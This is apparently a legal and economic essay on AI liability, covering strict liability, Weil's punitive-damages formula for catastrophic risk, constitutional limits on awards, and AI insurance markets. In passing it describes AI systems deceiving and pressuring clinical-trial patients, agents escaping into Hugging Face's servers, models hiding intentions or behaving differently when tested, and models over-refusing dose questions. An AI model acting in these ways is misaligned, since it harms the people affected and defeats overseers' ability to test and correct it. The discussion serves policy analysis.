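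Weil favors strict liability partly because courts in negligence cases examine only some of a defendant's choices. In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), he gives the example of an SUV that hits a pedestrian. A court asks whether the driver was drunk or speeding, but not whether the trip was necessary or whether a lighter car would have done. He expects courts to ask AI companies only whether they used well-established safety methods, not whether they should have built the system. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) argues that only strict liability rewards a company for inventing better methods, because reasonable care doesn't require anything the industry hasn't yet adopted.

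Ramakrishnan argues that releasing a model can itself be careless, based partly on a 1951 case about a cricket ball that hit a passer-by. The British judge Lord Reid said that if a ground can't be used for cricket without substantial risk, nobody should play there. Courts tolerate unnecessary car trips because society does, but society does not similarly tolerate releasing a dangerous AI model. The AI developers all defended themselves by saying they had taken reasonable precautions, and Ramakrishnan found none that had argued nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's dangerous behavior.

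Ramakrishnan is probably right about a model that its developer knew was dangerous and could not fix. A jury could find that developer careless without relying on economic theory. Weil's point is stronger for less obvious choices, such as whether to train a somewhat more capable model this year or next. A jury seems very unlikely to find a company with good safety practices careless just because it built another model.

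But strict liability governs that choice only if the company can pay. Suppose a model would earn its developer $300 million before safety costs, and the risks are those in the earlier example. The comprehensive regime costs $200 million and leaves $200 million of expected harm, so even with it, the release would cost society more than the developer earns. A developer that could pay the full $200 billion would not release the model under strict liability. Under negligence, it would release the model with the comprehensive regime and keep $100 million, and others would bear the remaining risk. A developer with $5 billion would release the model with only the basic regime under either rule and expect to make $240 million.

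If the public gained $150 million from the model beyond what the developer earned, releasing it with the comprehensive regime would be worthwhile, but strict liability would still lead the rich developer to hold it back. Weil responds that governments should subsidize useful AI directly instead of excusing developers from paying for harm. Ramakrishnan objects that a general subsidy wouldn't affect how a model handles a particular question. If a developer had to pay whenever someone misused information about safe doses of a medicine, it would train its model to refuse questions about doses too often, however large its subsidy.

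That objection is persuasive when applied to everyday advice. Limiting strict liability to abnormally dangerous abilities, such as designing a new pathogen, could avoid it, but Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could define such abilities clearly. A model that can attack a power grid by itself seems to qualify, but one that finds flaws in complicated software might help defenders more than attackers. Limiting strict liability to harm above a certain size would be simpler, but strict liability would then apply mainly where developers are least able to pay.

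Another option is to use different rules for different products. In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue would hold AI financial advisers strictly liable for carrying out a transaction wrongly, but not for every loss their clients suffer, because the advisers can't control the market.

### When a safety test becomes evidence

A developer can also reduce what it expects to pay by not finding out how dangerous its model is. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden flaw that would cause $50 million of harm. A $1 million test would reveal the flaw, and a $5 million fix would reduce the harm to $20 million. On average, testing and fixing cost $2 million and reduce the expected harm from $10 million to $4 million, so the test is well worth running.

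The developer may still save money by skipping the test. Suppose that without it, victims could prove their case only 30% of the time, so the developer would expect to pay $3 million. The test creates a record of what caused any remaining harm and shows that the developer knew about it. If victims then won every time, the developer would expect to pay $4 million in damages on top of the $2 million for testing and fixing, for a total of $6 million. Skipping the test would therefore save it $3 million.

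The usual reply is that diligence also helps a company's defense. VandeHei and Allen expect developers' lawyers to argue that the companies spoke often about the dangers and worked hard to reduce them. If the test and the fix persuaded every jury that the developer had taken reasonable care, it would owe nothing for the remaining harm, and testing would save it $1 million. The developer in this example will test if it expects to lose fewer than a quarter of the cases that follow.

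Strict liability removes that defense, because even a careful developer has to pay. Ramakrishnan thinks it would make the problem worse in another way, because proof that a model caused harm would cost the company more. Proof that the company knew about the danger would still tend to raise the award.

Plaintiffs can also use developers' public warnings about AI, but these help some plaintiffs more than others. A company's warning that AI could help terrorists make a biological weapon is good evidence that the company foresaw that danger, but weak evidence that it knew its chatbot might encourage a teenager's suicide.

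Companies already show signs of caution in what they write. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger. But a company selling shares also wants to reassure investors, so fear of lawsuits may not be the reason. Securities law, by contrast, encourages disclosure, because investors can sue a company that hid an important risk.

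Silence is especially harmful with AI because so much of the expertise is inside the companies. Regulators often require makers of cars and chemicals to test their products and report problems, but Ramakrishnan notes that AI developers face no comparable regime. Lawsuits can partly make up for this by forcing companies to hand over internal documents, though usually only after someone has been hurt. Ramakrishnan cites research showing that lawyers for injured people have helped bring about car recalls, and other research suggesting that bad publicity deters companies more than the damages do.

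### Delay, competition and rescue

Even a developer that could pay damages may give little weight to a judgment that is years away. If it wants a 15% annual return on its money, paying $1 billion in eight years is equivalent to paying about $327 million today. It could also transfer some of its assets to shareholders before the judgment, although courts can sometimes reverse such payments. Weil acknowledges that courts may develop liability rules for AI too slowly, but argues that companies respond to the liability they expect, so legislatures should settle the rules early. That would reduce uncertainty about the law but would not shorten the wait for a judgment.

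Competition makes caution more expensive, because customers may switch to a rival while a developer runs more tests. If every developer faces the same liability, the rival has a reason to slow down too, but courts may be unable to hold a foreign company liable. Liability also doesn't cover some of the harm that competition causes. In one of Weil's examples, Meta releases a model that anyone can download, and Chinese companies learn from it and catch up with OpenAI. OpenAI then rushes to release a system that hurts people. No court would make Meta pay for that harm, even though its release helped cause it.

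The threat of damages can even encourage recklessness. A company that expects to go bankrupt has little left to lose, so it may take a risk that could save it. Ramakrishnan borrows the phrase "gamble for resurrection" for this. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in assets expects to owe $50 billion for a disaster it has already caused. It could rush out a new model that has a 10% chance of earning $60 billion and a separate 10% chance of causing another $100 billion of harm. The release would be bad for society, because the expected harm is $10 billion and the expected earnings are only $6 billion. But the owners will get nothing if the company doesn't release the model, and they will keep $30 billion after the company pays its damages if the model succeeds without causing another disaster.

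Other debts could put a developer in the same position. Williams calculates that Anthropic must increase its annual revenue to hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup what it has promised to spend on computing power. If growth stalled, a developer with commitments like these might be tempted to rush a risky model to market even if nobody was suing it.

Owners may also expect the government to rescue the company, perhaps because public services depend on its models. If a developer has $40 billion in assets and sees a 50% chance of a rescue that lets its owners keep their shares, it has only $20 billion at stake on average. In the example with three safety regimes, that would lead it to choose the advanced regime instead of the comprehensive one. A rescue that wiped out the shareholders would not have this effect. Ramakrishnan adds that executives and directors could still lose their jobs,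 wealth and reputations if the company failed, so they have a reason to be careful even if they expect a rescue.

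## Can punitive damages for small accidents cover the risk of a catastrophe?

A developer that could never pay for a catastrophe can still pay for smaller accidents. Weil wants to use those accidents to deter catastrophes. When an accident suggests that something much worse could have happened, the developer would pay punitive damages for the catastrophe it risked, in addition to paying for the harm it did. His proposal builds on an older argument about wrongdoers who usually escape liability.

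### Paying for the cases that never reach court

Suppose a company carelessly causes five accidents that each do $1 million of harm, but only one victim sues and wins. If the company pays that victim $1 million, it has covered a fifth of the harm. Polinsky and Shavell argue in *Punitive Damages: An Economic Analysis* (1998) that courts should use punitive damages to cover the rest. A wrongdoer who pays in one case out of n should pay n times the harm in that case, so the company would pay $5 million, of which $4 million is punitive.

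*Punitive Damages as Societal Damages* (Sharkey, 2003) traces the idea to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who wanted punishments to rise with the chance of escaping them. Under this rule, it mostly doesn't matter how outrageous the conduct was or how rich the company is, although American courts consider both.

The multiplier would correct the incentive to release a model's weights so that victims can't trace harm to the model. In the earlier example, release raised the harm from $10 million a year to $30 million but cut the developer's bill from $8 million to $3 million. If courts multiplied damages by 1.25 for the hosted model and by ten for the released one, the developer would pay for all the harm either way, so hosting the model would be cheaper as well as safer.

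Estimating n is difficult. For companies that dump toxic waste at night, Polinsky and Shavell suggest counting the traffic on nearby roads to estimate how often a witness would drive past. It would be much harder to estimate how many undetected attacks criminals had carried out with an open-weight model.

### Charging for a catastrophe that did not happen

The multiplier covers harm that happened but never led to a successful lawsuit. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) extends it to uninsurable risk, the risk of harm so large that neither the developer nor its insurers could pay. Nobody could collect damages after such a catastrophe, so Weil would have courts charge for the risk earlier, when someone sues the developer over a related accident. The latest version of the paper is titled *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. The Berkman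 Klein Center's announcement of a February 2026 talk by Weil, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, lists punitive damages alongside strict liability and compulsory insurance.

In Weil's main example, an AI system running a clinical trial of a risky drug can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and pressures patients into taking part. Some of them fall ill and can sue over their illness. But the developer released a system that would deceive people to reach a goal, and it couldn't have been sure that the harm would be so limited. Weil would make the developer pay punitive damages for taking that risk, in addition to compensating the patients.

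Only uninsurable harm counts toward the extra charge, because victims of smaller harms can sue when the harm happens. The paper sets the threshold for uninsurable harm at $1 trillion. Weil told Filan that courts should start with a lower figure and raise it for a company that proves it can buy more insurance.

*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, a post in which Weil explains the calculation, gives this formula for the punitive damages owed to one plaintiff:

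S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| S | Punitive damages for this plaintiff | $2.4 billion |
| N | Expected uninsurable harm, as a reasonable person would have estimated it when the developer trained or released the model | $80 billion |
| CP | This plaintiff's compensatory damages | $2 million |
| CT | Total expected harm that victims could collect for | $100 million |
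| EP | How much the uninsurable risk falls when the developer takes precautions against this plaintiff's injury | 0.75 |
| EA | The average of that figure across all the injuries that victims could collect for | 0.5 |

The last two terms are elasticities. If precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected injury also halve the uninsurable risk, EP is 1. If they reduce the uninsurable risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2.

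In the example, the model carries a one-in-a-million risk of human extinction. Eight billion lives at $10 million each come to $80,000 trillion, and a millionth of that is $80 billion. The plaintiff suffered 2% of the compensable harm, which gives a basic share of $1.6 billion. Precautions against this injury reduce the extinction risk 1.5 times as much as average, which raises the award to $2.4 billion, or 1,200 times the plaintiff's compensation.

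If every victim sues and EA is weighted by the size of each injury, the awards add up to N. The charge could change a developer's decision. Weil gives the example of a company whose model has a 50% chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. Without the charge, the company expects to gain $50 billion by releasing the model. If it expects to pay the $80 billion charge, it expects to lose $30 billion and should not release it.

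Weil defines CT as expected harm, but then suggests measuring the harm that the system has actually done. Suppose the $100 million accident had only a 10% chance of happening, so the expected harm was $10 million. If the court divides by the actual harm, the developer pays $80 billion when the accident happens, or $8 billion on average. Dividing by the expected harm raises those amounts to $800 billion and $80 billion. Only the second method makes the developer's expected payment equal N, but $800 billion is six times Anthropic's cash.

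### What the Constitution allows

The U.S. Supreme Court has held that grossly excessive punitive damages violate the constitutional right to due process. None of its leading cases involved punitive damages as high as 1,200 times the compensatory damages.

| Case | Compensation | Punitive damages | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TXO v. Alliance* (1993) | $19,000 | $10 million | 526 | Upheld |
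| *BMW v. Gore* (1996) | $4,000 | $2 million | 500 | Struck down |
| *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) | $1 million | $145 million | 145 | Struck down |
| *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) | $821,000 | $79.5 million | 97 | Sent back to Oregon, where it survived |
| Weil's formula, in the example | $2 million | $2.4 billion | 1,200 | |

In *Gore*, BMW had sold a man a repainted car as new. The Court told judges to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, how the punitive award compares with the harm, and what fines the law sets for similar conduct. In *State Farm*, an insurer had refused in bad faith to settle a claim against its customers. The Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy due process. At nine times the compensation, the plaintiff in the example would get $18 million instead of $2.4 billion, and all the victims together would get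 $900 million, about 1% of N.

*State Farm* also makes it harder to justify a high ratio of punitive to compensatory damages on the ground that the defendant might have escaped liability. According to Sharkey, the trial court found that the insurer would be punished in at most one case out of 50,000. Under Polinsky and Shavell's rule, that would justify damages of $50 billion. The Supreme Court replied that this argument had little to do with the harm to the plaintiffs, though it repeated that a hard-to-detect injury might justify a higher ratio. *Economic Analysis of Punitive Damages* (Sharkey 2013) concludes that the Court has all but rejected economic deterrence in favor of retribution.

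The plaintiffs' lawyer in *State Farm* asked a Utah jury to hold the insurer accountable for what it did across the country. Sharkey reads the decision mainly as a limit on how far a state can reach beyond its borders. If a California jury could count only the danger to California's 39 million people, N would fall from $80 billion to $390 million.

*Williams* is a more basic obstacle, because under Weil's formula almost the whole award is for danger to people who aren't in court. In that case, a smoker's widow won punitive damages after her lawyer asked the jury to think of all the other smokers in Oregon. The Court held that a state may not use such damages "to punish a defendant for injury that it inflicts upon nonparties" (quoted in Colby 2008). Jurors may consider the danger to others when they judge how reprehensible the conduct was, but may not punish the defendant directly for harming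 them.

The best precedent for Weil is *TXO*, in which an oil company tried to cheat another out of royalties. The Court upheld the award partly because the scheme would have done far more harm if it had succeeded. Weil writes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that there is no precedent for basing punitive damages on unrealized risks. *TXO* suggests he is too pessimistic, but it would not help him much, because *Williams* limited the principle to potential harm to the plaintiff. If a court added $10 million for the plaintiff's possible death to the $2 million injury, nine times the total would be $108 million, less than 5% of what the formula requires.

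### What a new law could change

Plaintiffs must usually show malice or recklessness to get punitive damages, and they rarely get them. In 1996, plaintiffs in large American counties received punitive damages in 4.5% of the trials they won. A developer that saw a dangerous test result and released its model anyway might be reckless, but one that was only careless, or strictly liable without being careless, usually would not be. Weil doubts that courts will drop this requirement, because they have not done so in the decades since Polinsky and Shavell made the economic case for a different rule.

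A state legislature could drop it. It could also tell juries to use a particular formula and announce the rule before any accident happens, as Weil recommends for AI liability in general.

Weil suggests that a clear statute might satisfy due process because it would warn developers of what they could owe. That would address *Gore*'s concern about fair notice, but a statute can't override the Constitution, so a jury still could not punish a developer for endangering people who aren't in court. A federal statute could at least deal with the problem of state borders.

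The politics are also difficult. Weil acknowledges that legislatures almost never make it easier to sue, and says many state legislators he has spoken to fear the technology lobby. He would be more hopeful if politicians were seriously considering a ban or a pause, because making companies pay for harm would then look moderate.

### Paying society instead of the plaintiff

Sharkey justifies large awards differently, arguing that punitive damages often compensate, if crudely, for harm the defendant did to people who never sued. She thinks courts should acknowledge this openly and award "societal damages" separately. The money would go to the other victims where possible, and otherwise to a fund for that kind of harm. Because these damages would compensate for losses rather than punish the defendant, they might avoid some of the constitutional limits on punitive damages.

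When Sharkey wrote, eight states already sent part of each punitive award to a public fund. Ohio's supreme court did the same without a statute in 2002, when it sent most of a $30 million award against an insurer to cancer research. The insurer had cut off payments for a woman who later died of cancer. Other judges have used punitive damages as leverage. A federal judge in Kansas cut a $10 million award to $1.35 million after the company agreed to withdraw a product linked to toxic shock syndrome, but an appeals court ruled that he had no power to reduce the award in this way.

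Sharkey's theory works well for harm like the $5 overcharges in the shopping assistant example, where millions of people lost money but hardly any would sue. It fits a catastrophe that never happened poorly, because she wants punitive damages to cover "real and identifiable" losses. One could reply that being in danger is itself a loss. N would then come to $10 for each person on Earth, and a court would have to accept the theory, discussed earlier, that risk is a harm.

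Her work helps Weil more on the question of who should get the money. He would send part of the punitive damages to a fund for AI safety, since a plaintiff with a $2 million injury doesn't need $2.4 billion. The developer's incentive stays the same as long as it pays the full amount. But if the plaintiff keeps only 1%, or $24 million, the developer could offer $100 million to settle, and the plaintiff would accept. The developer would then pay about 4% of the intended sum, unless the law also gave the fund a claim on settlements.

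### How large is N?

A court would have to estimate the chance that a particular model would end the world. In a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, cited in Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), 38% to 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was worded. Those estimates were for advanced AI as a whole. If 1,000 models shared a 10% risk equally, each would carry a risk of 1 in 10,000. Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary would put the risk near zero.

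| Extinction risk from one model | N | Punitive damages in the example | Multiple of compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 billion | $80 million | $2.4 million | 1.2 |
| 1 in 1 million | $80 billion | $2.4 billion | 1,200 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $8 trillion | $240 billion | 120,000 |
| 1 in 100 | $800 trillion | $24 trillion | 12 million |

If the victims' total punitive damages can't exceed nine times their $100 million of harm, the formula works fully only for risks below about 1 in 89 million. Without that limit, the developer's wealth is the next constraint. Anthropic's cash would cover N up to a risk of about 1 in 610,000, and OpenAI's whole valuation would cover it up to about 1 in 64,000. The formula is therefore least able to cover the risks that people worry about most.

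Weil expects experts to testify for both sides, and he trusts juries' errors to average out, as he does with other awards. But an average means little when estimates differ this much. If half of juries believe the risk is 1 in a billion and half believe it is 1 in 10,000, the average N is about $4 trillion, and the skeptical half has almost no effect on it. Weil also argues that regulators would need to know even more than juries, since they must decide how to respond to a risk as well as estimate its size. But sometimes a regulator needs only a rough estimate. To justify a $5 million safeguard that removes a tenth of the risk, a regulator only has to believe that the risk is above 1 in 1.6 billion.

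Model evaluations, which are tests of what a model can and will do, might narrow the range. Weil suggests using one set of tests to estimate the chance that a model could cause a particular catastrophe, and another to estimate the chance that it would do so if it could. If those chances are 10% and 1 in 100,000, the risk is 1 in a million. The court would multiply the risk of each catastrophe by the harm it would cause and add up the results. The total would be a minimum, because it leaves out any catastrophe that nobody thought to test for.

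A developer could run enough tests to measure quite small probabilities of misbehavior. If a model behaved well in 300,000 independent test runs, the developer could be 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than 1 in 100,000 such runs. This estimate applies outside testing only if the tests resemble the real situation. A model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested, and nobody can safely give it a real opportunity to seize power.

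A simpler formula would leave less to argue about. The economist Robin Hanson proposed giving juries a checklist of ways an accident could resemble an AI catastrophe. Each item ticked would multiply the damages by a fixed number. If that number were 3, four ticks would multiply the damages by 81. Weil objects that this treats every item as equally important, and that many of the items aren't yes-or-no questions. He would accept a fixed formula if someone found a good one.

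The value of what extinction would destroy is also in dispute. Awards for a death usually leave out the dead person's own loss, and a quick, painless extinction would leave no medical bills, no pain and no grieving relatives. Weil points out that current law, read literally, would therefore set the damages at zero. He doubts that a court would do this, but recommends changing the statutes.

The $80 billion figure counts only people alive today, but Weil told Filan that developers should also feel the loss of "all future civilization". If ten billion people would be born in each century for the next million years, counting them equally would raise N to $1,000 trillion, 12,500 times as much. If a court discounted their lives at 2% a year, as it might discount lost wages, N would rise only to about $130 billion. Courts have no settled way to choose between these figures, or to decide whether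 someone who is never born has lost anything.

### Catastrophes without warnings, and warnings without catastrophes

Weil's proposal depends on near misses, and the escape of OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face's servers was close to one. Suppose Hugging Face lost $2 million, nobody else lost anything, and the tests carried a 1-in-100,000 risk of causing $1 trillion in damage. N would be $10 million, and all of it would go to Hugging Face. That is five times its loss, a ratio courts often allow, but the award would still be for danger to other people. The prospect of that award might also have given Hugging Face a reason to sue, which it had not done when LASST brought its own case.

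Some catastrophes might come without such a warning. A model capable enough to do enormous damage might also be capable enough to hide its intentions until it could succeed. Weil answers that the law doesn't need many near misses, or even any, as long as developers think one is likely to come before the catastrophe. He also expects some dangerous models to reveal themselves early, because they have only short-term goals or try to seize power too soon. But he concedes that liability can't handle uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce warnings, and says other policies must deal with them.

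Developers might also prevent the small accidents that serve as warnings without making a catastrophe less likely. In the clinical trial example, a developer could have a person check every consent form. That would prevent the lawsuits but leave the AI system just as likely to deceive people elsewhere. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people try to improve their score on it.

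Weil addresses this with the elasticity term, which measures how much fixing the cause of an accident would also reduce the extinction risk. Suppose two accidents each do $50 million of harm. The first came from bad dosing advice, and fixing that problem would hardly affect the extinction risk, so its elasticity is 0.02. The second came from deception, and fixing that would reduce the extinction risk in proportion, so its elasticity is 1. The victims of the bad advice would share about $1.6 billion in punitive damages and the victims of the deception about $78.4 billion, which gives the developer a much stronger reason to fix the deception.

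This works only if some accidents are closely related to the catastrophe. The formula divides each elasticity by the average, so it affects how much each victim receives but not the total. If both accidents had an elasticity of 0.02, each group would receive $40 billion, even though preventing either accident would do almost nothing to prevent extinction. The developer would have an $80 billion incentive to prevent small accidents but very little to make its model safer. Weil writes that punitive damages should be available only to the extent that the best precautions against the accident would also reduce the uninsurable risk. A court would have to reduce the total when every elasticity is low to achieve that.

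The problem gets worse when N is more than the developer can pay. Suppose a developer with $131 billion faces a 10% chance of a near miss and a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing extinction. Under ordinary liability, its expected loss from the catastrophe is at most $13 million. Under Weil's proposal, the near miss would bankrupt it, so its expected loss is about $13 billion, a thousand times as much. But halving the extinction risk would save it nothing, because N would still be $4 trillion, far more than it has. It could save money only by making the near miss less likely. If the same precautions prevent both, the proposal would greatly improve safety. If they don't, the developer could prevent near misses without reducing the extinction risk, and the public would get fewer warnings.

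An economic model by Chen and Hua partly supports this approach. They find that making developers pay more than the actual harm for ordinary losses can benefit society, partly by discouraging them from giving AI systems too much autonomy. This can work fully when research makes AI safer in general, but when companies can direct research specifically at extreme risks, no liability rule leads them to make the best choices, and regulation that limits those risks can do better.

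### Would developers get the message?

Trout doubts that Weil's punitive damages would lead developers to take more care. A developer would have to draw conclusions about a different and much larger danger from a jury's award for one accident, which Trout calls "a very oblique and noisy signal". Trout expects some companies to decide that good lawyers are a safer investment than safety research. Persuading juries to halve N would save a developer as much as halving the danger. Plaintiffs' lawyers would have a reason to argue for a larger N, since a one-third fee on $2.4 billion is $800 million.

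There is little direct evidence that punitive damages make companies more careful. W. Kip Viscusi's *The Social Costs of Punitive Damages Against Corporations* (1998) compared states with and without punitive damages and found no significant difference in accident rates, chemical spills or medical malpractice injuries. Theodore Eisenberg and Martin Wells replied that Viscusi had misunderstood some states' rules, and Eisenberg added that the sample was too small to detect an effect. Ordinary punitive damages are also far smaller than those Weil proposes.

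Trout instead proposes that the government charge developers a fee before each large training run, based on a survey of experts about specific disasters. Developers could see from the survey questions which risks to reduce to lower their fee. Weil, speaking to Filan, rejected a similar idea, a tax on risky models, because nobody can yet judge how dangerous a model is before its release, whereas an accident reveals something about how it fails.

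But Weil's own formula uses what a reasonable developer would have estimated before the accident. He writes in his post that evaluators may use the accident to decide which catastrophes to examine, but not to raise their estimate of how likely those were. Waiting for a lawsuit therefore helps less than he suggests. The court would have to estimate much the same number as Trout's experts, although it could make the developer disclose what it knew when releasing the model.

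## Can insurers put a price on catastrophic AI risk?

An insurer also has to estimate the chance of a disaster, but unlike a jury or a panel of experts, it loses money if its estimate is too low. Compulsory insurance could therefore charge a developer for the risk of a catastrophe in advance, while the developer still has money to pay. As of late 2026, however, insurers are mostly trying to exclude AI risk from their policies.

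### From probability to premium

The fair premium for a policy is the expected harm it covers. If an AI system has a 1% chance each year of causing a $100 billion loss, the fair premium for full cover is $1 billion a year. If the chance is 0.01%, it is $10 million. An insurer that thought these two probabilities equally plausible would charge $505 million, nearly all of it because of the higher one. Fire insurers can estimate probabilities from past fires, but nobody has a record of AI catastrophes, so two competent insurers might well disagree by a factor of 100.

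Insurers also charge for the money they must keep available to pay claims. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 houses, each worth $300,000 and each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of burning down in a year. It expects ten fires, costing $3 million. If the fires are independent, more than 20 houses will burn in only about one year in 600, so $6 million is nearly always enough to pay the claims on $3 billion of property.

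To insure against a single $100 billion catastrophe, somebody must have the whole sum available. If investors wanted an extra 5% a year for putting that money at risk, the insurer would have to pay them $5 billion a year. That is five times the fair premium if the annual risk is 1%, and 500 times the fair premium if it is 0.01%. The cost would be lower if the same money also backed unrelated risks, such as hurricanes.

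Insurers often judge whether a risk is insurable by nine criteria that Baruch Berliner of the reinsurer Swiss Re published in 1982. For example, the insurer should be able to bear the largest possible loss, and customers shouldn't know much more about the risk than the insurer does. The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, found in 2025 that generative AI failed three of the criteria outright, including those two. The assessment appears in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank CSIS. One concern is that thousands of companies use the same few models, so a single defect could lead to thousands of claims at once.

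### When cover makes a developer more careful

Insurance can also make people careless because somebody else will pay for the damage, a problem economists call moral hazard. Suppose a rich developer can spend $100 million to cut the chance of a $20 billion accident from 2% to 1%. Without insurance, the precaution saves the developer $200 million in expected damages, so it is worthwhile. With full insurance at a fixed premium, it saves the developer nothing. The incentive returns only if the insurer notices the precaution and cuts the premium by more than $100 million.

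Insurance can be an improvement when a developer couldn't pay for the harm itself. The earlier developer, for example, has $5 billion in assets and might cause $200 billion of harm. The table shows its total expected cost, in millions of dollars, under each safety regime if the law made it strictly liable and required it to buy insurance at a fair premium. The policy pays first, and the developer then pays as much of the rest as its assets allow.

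| Required insurance | Basic regime | Advanced regime | Comprehensive regime | Developer chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 75 | 205 | Basic |
| $20 billion, premium depends on the regime | 260 | 175 | 225 | Advanced |
| $20 billion, premium is $200 million for everyone | 260 | 275 | 405 | Basic |
| $200 billion, premium depends on the regime | 2,010 | 1,050 | 400 | Comprehensive |

Full coverage would lead to the safest choice, but no insurer sells a $200 billion policy. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, estimates that even airlines and nuclear operators, by combining several policies, can buy at most about $20 billion of coverage. That much coverage would still move this developer from the basic regime to the advanced one, provided the insurer can tell which regime the developer uses. If the insurer charges everyone the same premium, the developer does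 no more for safety than it would without insurance.

A uniform premium also drives away the safest customers. A developer that already used the comprehensive regime would pay $200 million for cover whose fair price is $20 million, so it would drop the policy if the law allowed. The insurer would be left with the riskiest developers, a problem known as adverse selection.

### What insurers sell in late 2026

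Most business policies don't mention AI. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that this omission could lead to disputes over claims. Courts tend to read an ambiguous policy in the customer's favor, so insurers may already be covering AI losses that they never charged for. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re concluded in February 2026 that general liability insurers do not model or price AI risks.

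Many insurers are now preparing to exclude AI risks from their policies. Verisk, which publishes standard policy wording, offers three exclusions for general liability insurance. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and injuries such as defamation if they arise from generative AI, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The insurer W.R. Berkley has written an even broader exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals. It applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a defendant could lose its cover just because a plaintiff alleged that AI was involved.

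More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, CSIS reports, and state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April. Insurers may not use every exclusion they file. AIG, for example, said it had no current plans to apply its own. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that she expects insurers to adopt exclusions quickly, but that nobody will know how widely until policies come up for renewal. Verisk's Joe Lam defended the exclusions, saying that an insurer unable to exclude AI might refuse to cover the customer at all.

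These exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI, whose contracts with developers often leave them with the loss too. OpenAI's standard terms limit what it owes a business customer to the fees paid in the previous 12 months, except for claims over intellectual property. If a hospital's AI tool injures patients, the hospital may have no insurer or developer to share the cost. Patients can still sue the developer, because they never agreed to its terms.

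There is a small market for insurance specifically for AI. Munich Re's product pays if a system performs worse than an agreed standard. Armilla offers up to $25 million in coverage per customer, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million. Such policies could help a company whose hiring software proves faulty, but $50 million would cover only 0.05% of the losses from a $100 billion catastrophe.

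Frontier developers can buy more cover, though still very little compared with the losses from a catastrophe. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. Anthropic's insurance did not pay all of its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). In its IPO filing, Anthropic warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*) and that losses from a catastrophic incident could exceed insurers' capacity or expertise (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*).

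A lack of expertise may limit insurance for AI developers as much as a lack of capital. If the largest customers in other industries can buy billions of dollars of cover, insurers have enough capital to sell OpenAI more than $300 million. They hold back partly because they can't estimate the risk. Trout is all but certain that existing policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure, so developers' current cover would probably not pay for the worst events.

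EconoFact reports that some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money to insure themselves. A company can do this through a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent. A captive may help its parent plan for losses, but it adds no outside money unless it buys reinsurance, and no independent company checks whether the parent is being careful.

### Trout's case for insurers as regulators

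Trout argues that insurers could make frontier developers safer, but probably won't unless governments intervene. He works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance, so he has an interest in the conclusion. He says he finished the research before joining and that the company did not fund it.

In his framework, insurance reduces harm if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard that the cover creates. An insurer can inspect customers, set conditions, pay for safety research and charge less to those who take precautions. These efforts can improve on having no insurance only if customers would take too little care without it. Whether they do depends on the kind of customer, risk and insurer, and on how insurers compete.

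Trout sees little room for improvement where a product injures its own buyers, since a company that sells bad products loses customers anyway. He sees much more where a rare disaster hurts strangers, such as when a model escapes during testing and commits large cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down.

He doesn't think limited assets are the main reason large developers take too little care. He asks whether Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. He guesses not, and thinks founders' overconfidence and the race for customers matter more. Safety research is also expensive, and rivals can copy the results. A disaster like the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant would damage the whole industry, so each developer also benefits from the others' caution without paying for it.

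An insurer that covered all the leading developers would have better incentives to fund research that reduces losses. Suppose a $300 million research program would save each of five developers $100 million in expected losses. No developer would pay for it alone, but an insurer covering all five would save $500 million. Five competing insurers would have the same problem as the developers, which is why Trout wants a single specialized insurer.

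### What cyber insurance taught

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, two scholars of cyber insurance, expect AI insurers to do much less for safety. In a 2025 study that CSIS summarizes, they found that cyber insurers competed on low prices and broad cover instead of demanding better security. The insurers set shallow security requirements and enforced them inconsistently. They also routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which may have helped finance further attacks.

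*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) accepts part of this criticism. After some cyberattacks, lawyers provided by the insurer stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company, because the findings might have become evidence of negligence. That reduced the chance of paying damages but made another attack easier. An AI developer's insurer would have the same reason to discourage a written report on a near miss.

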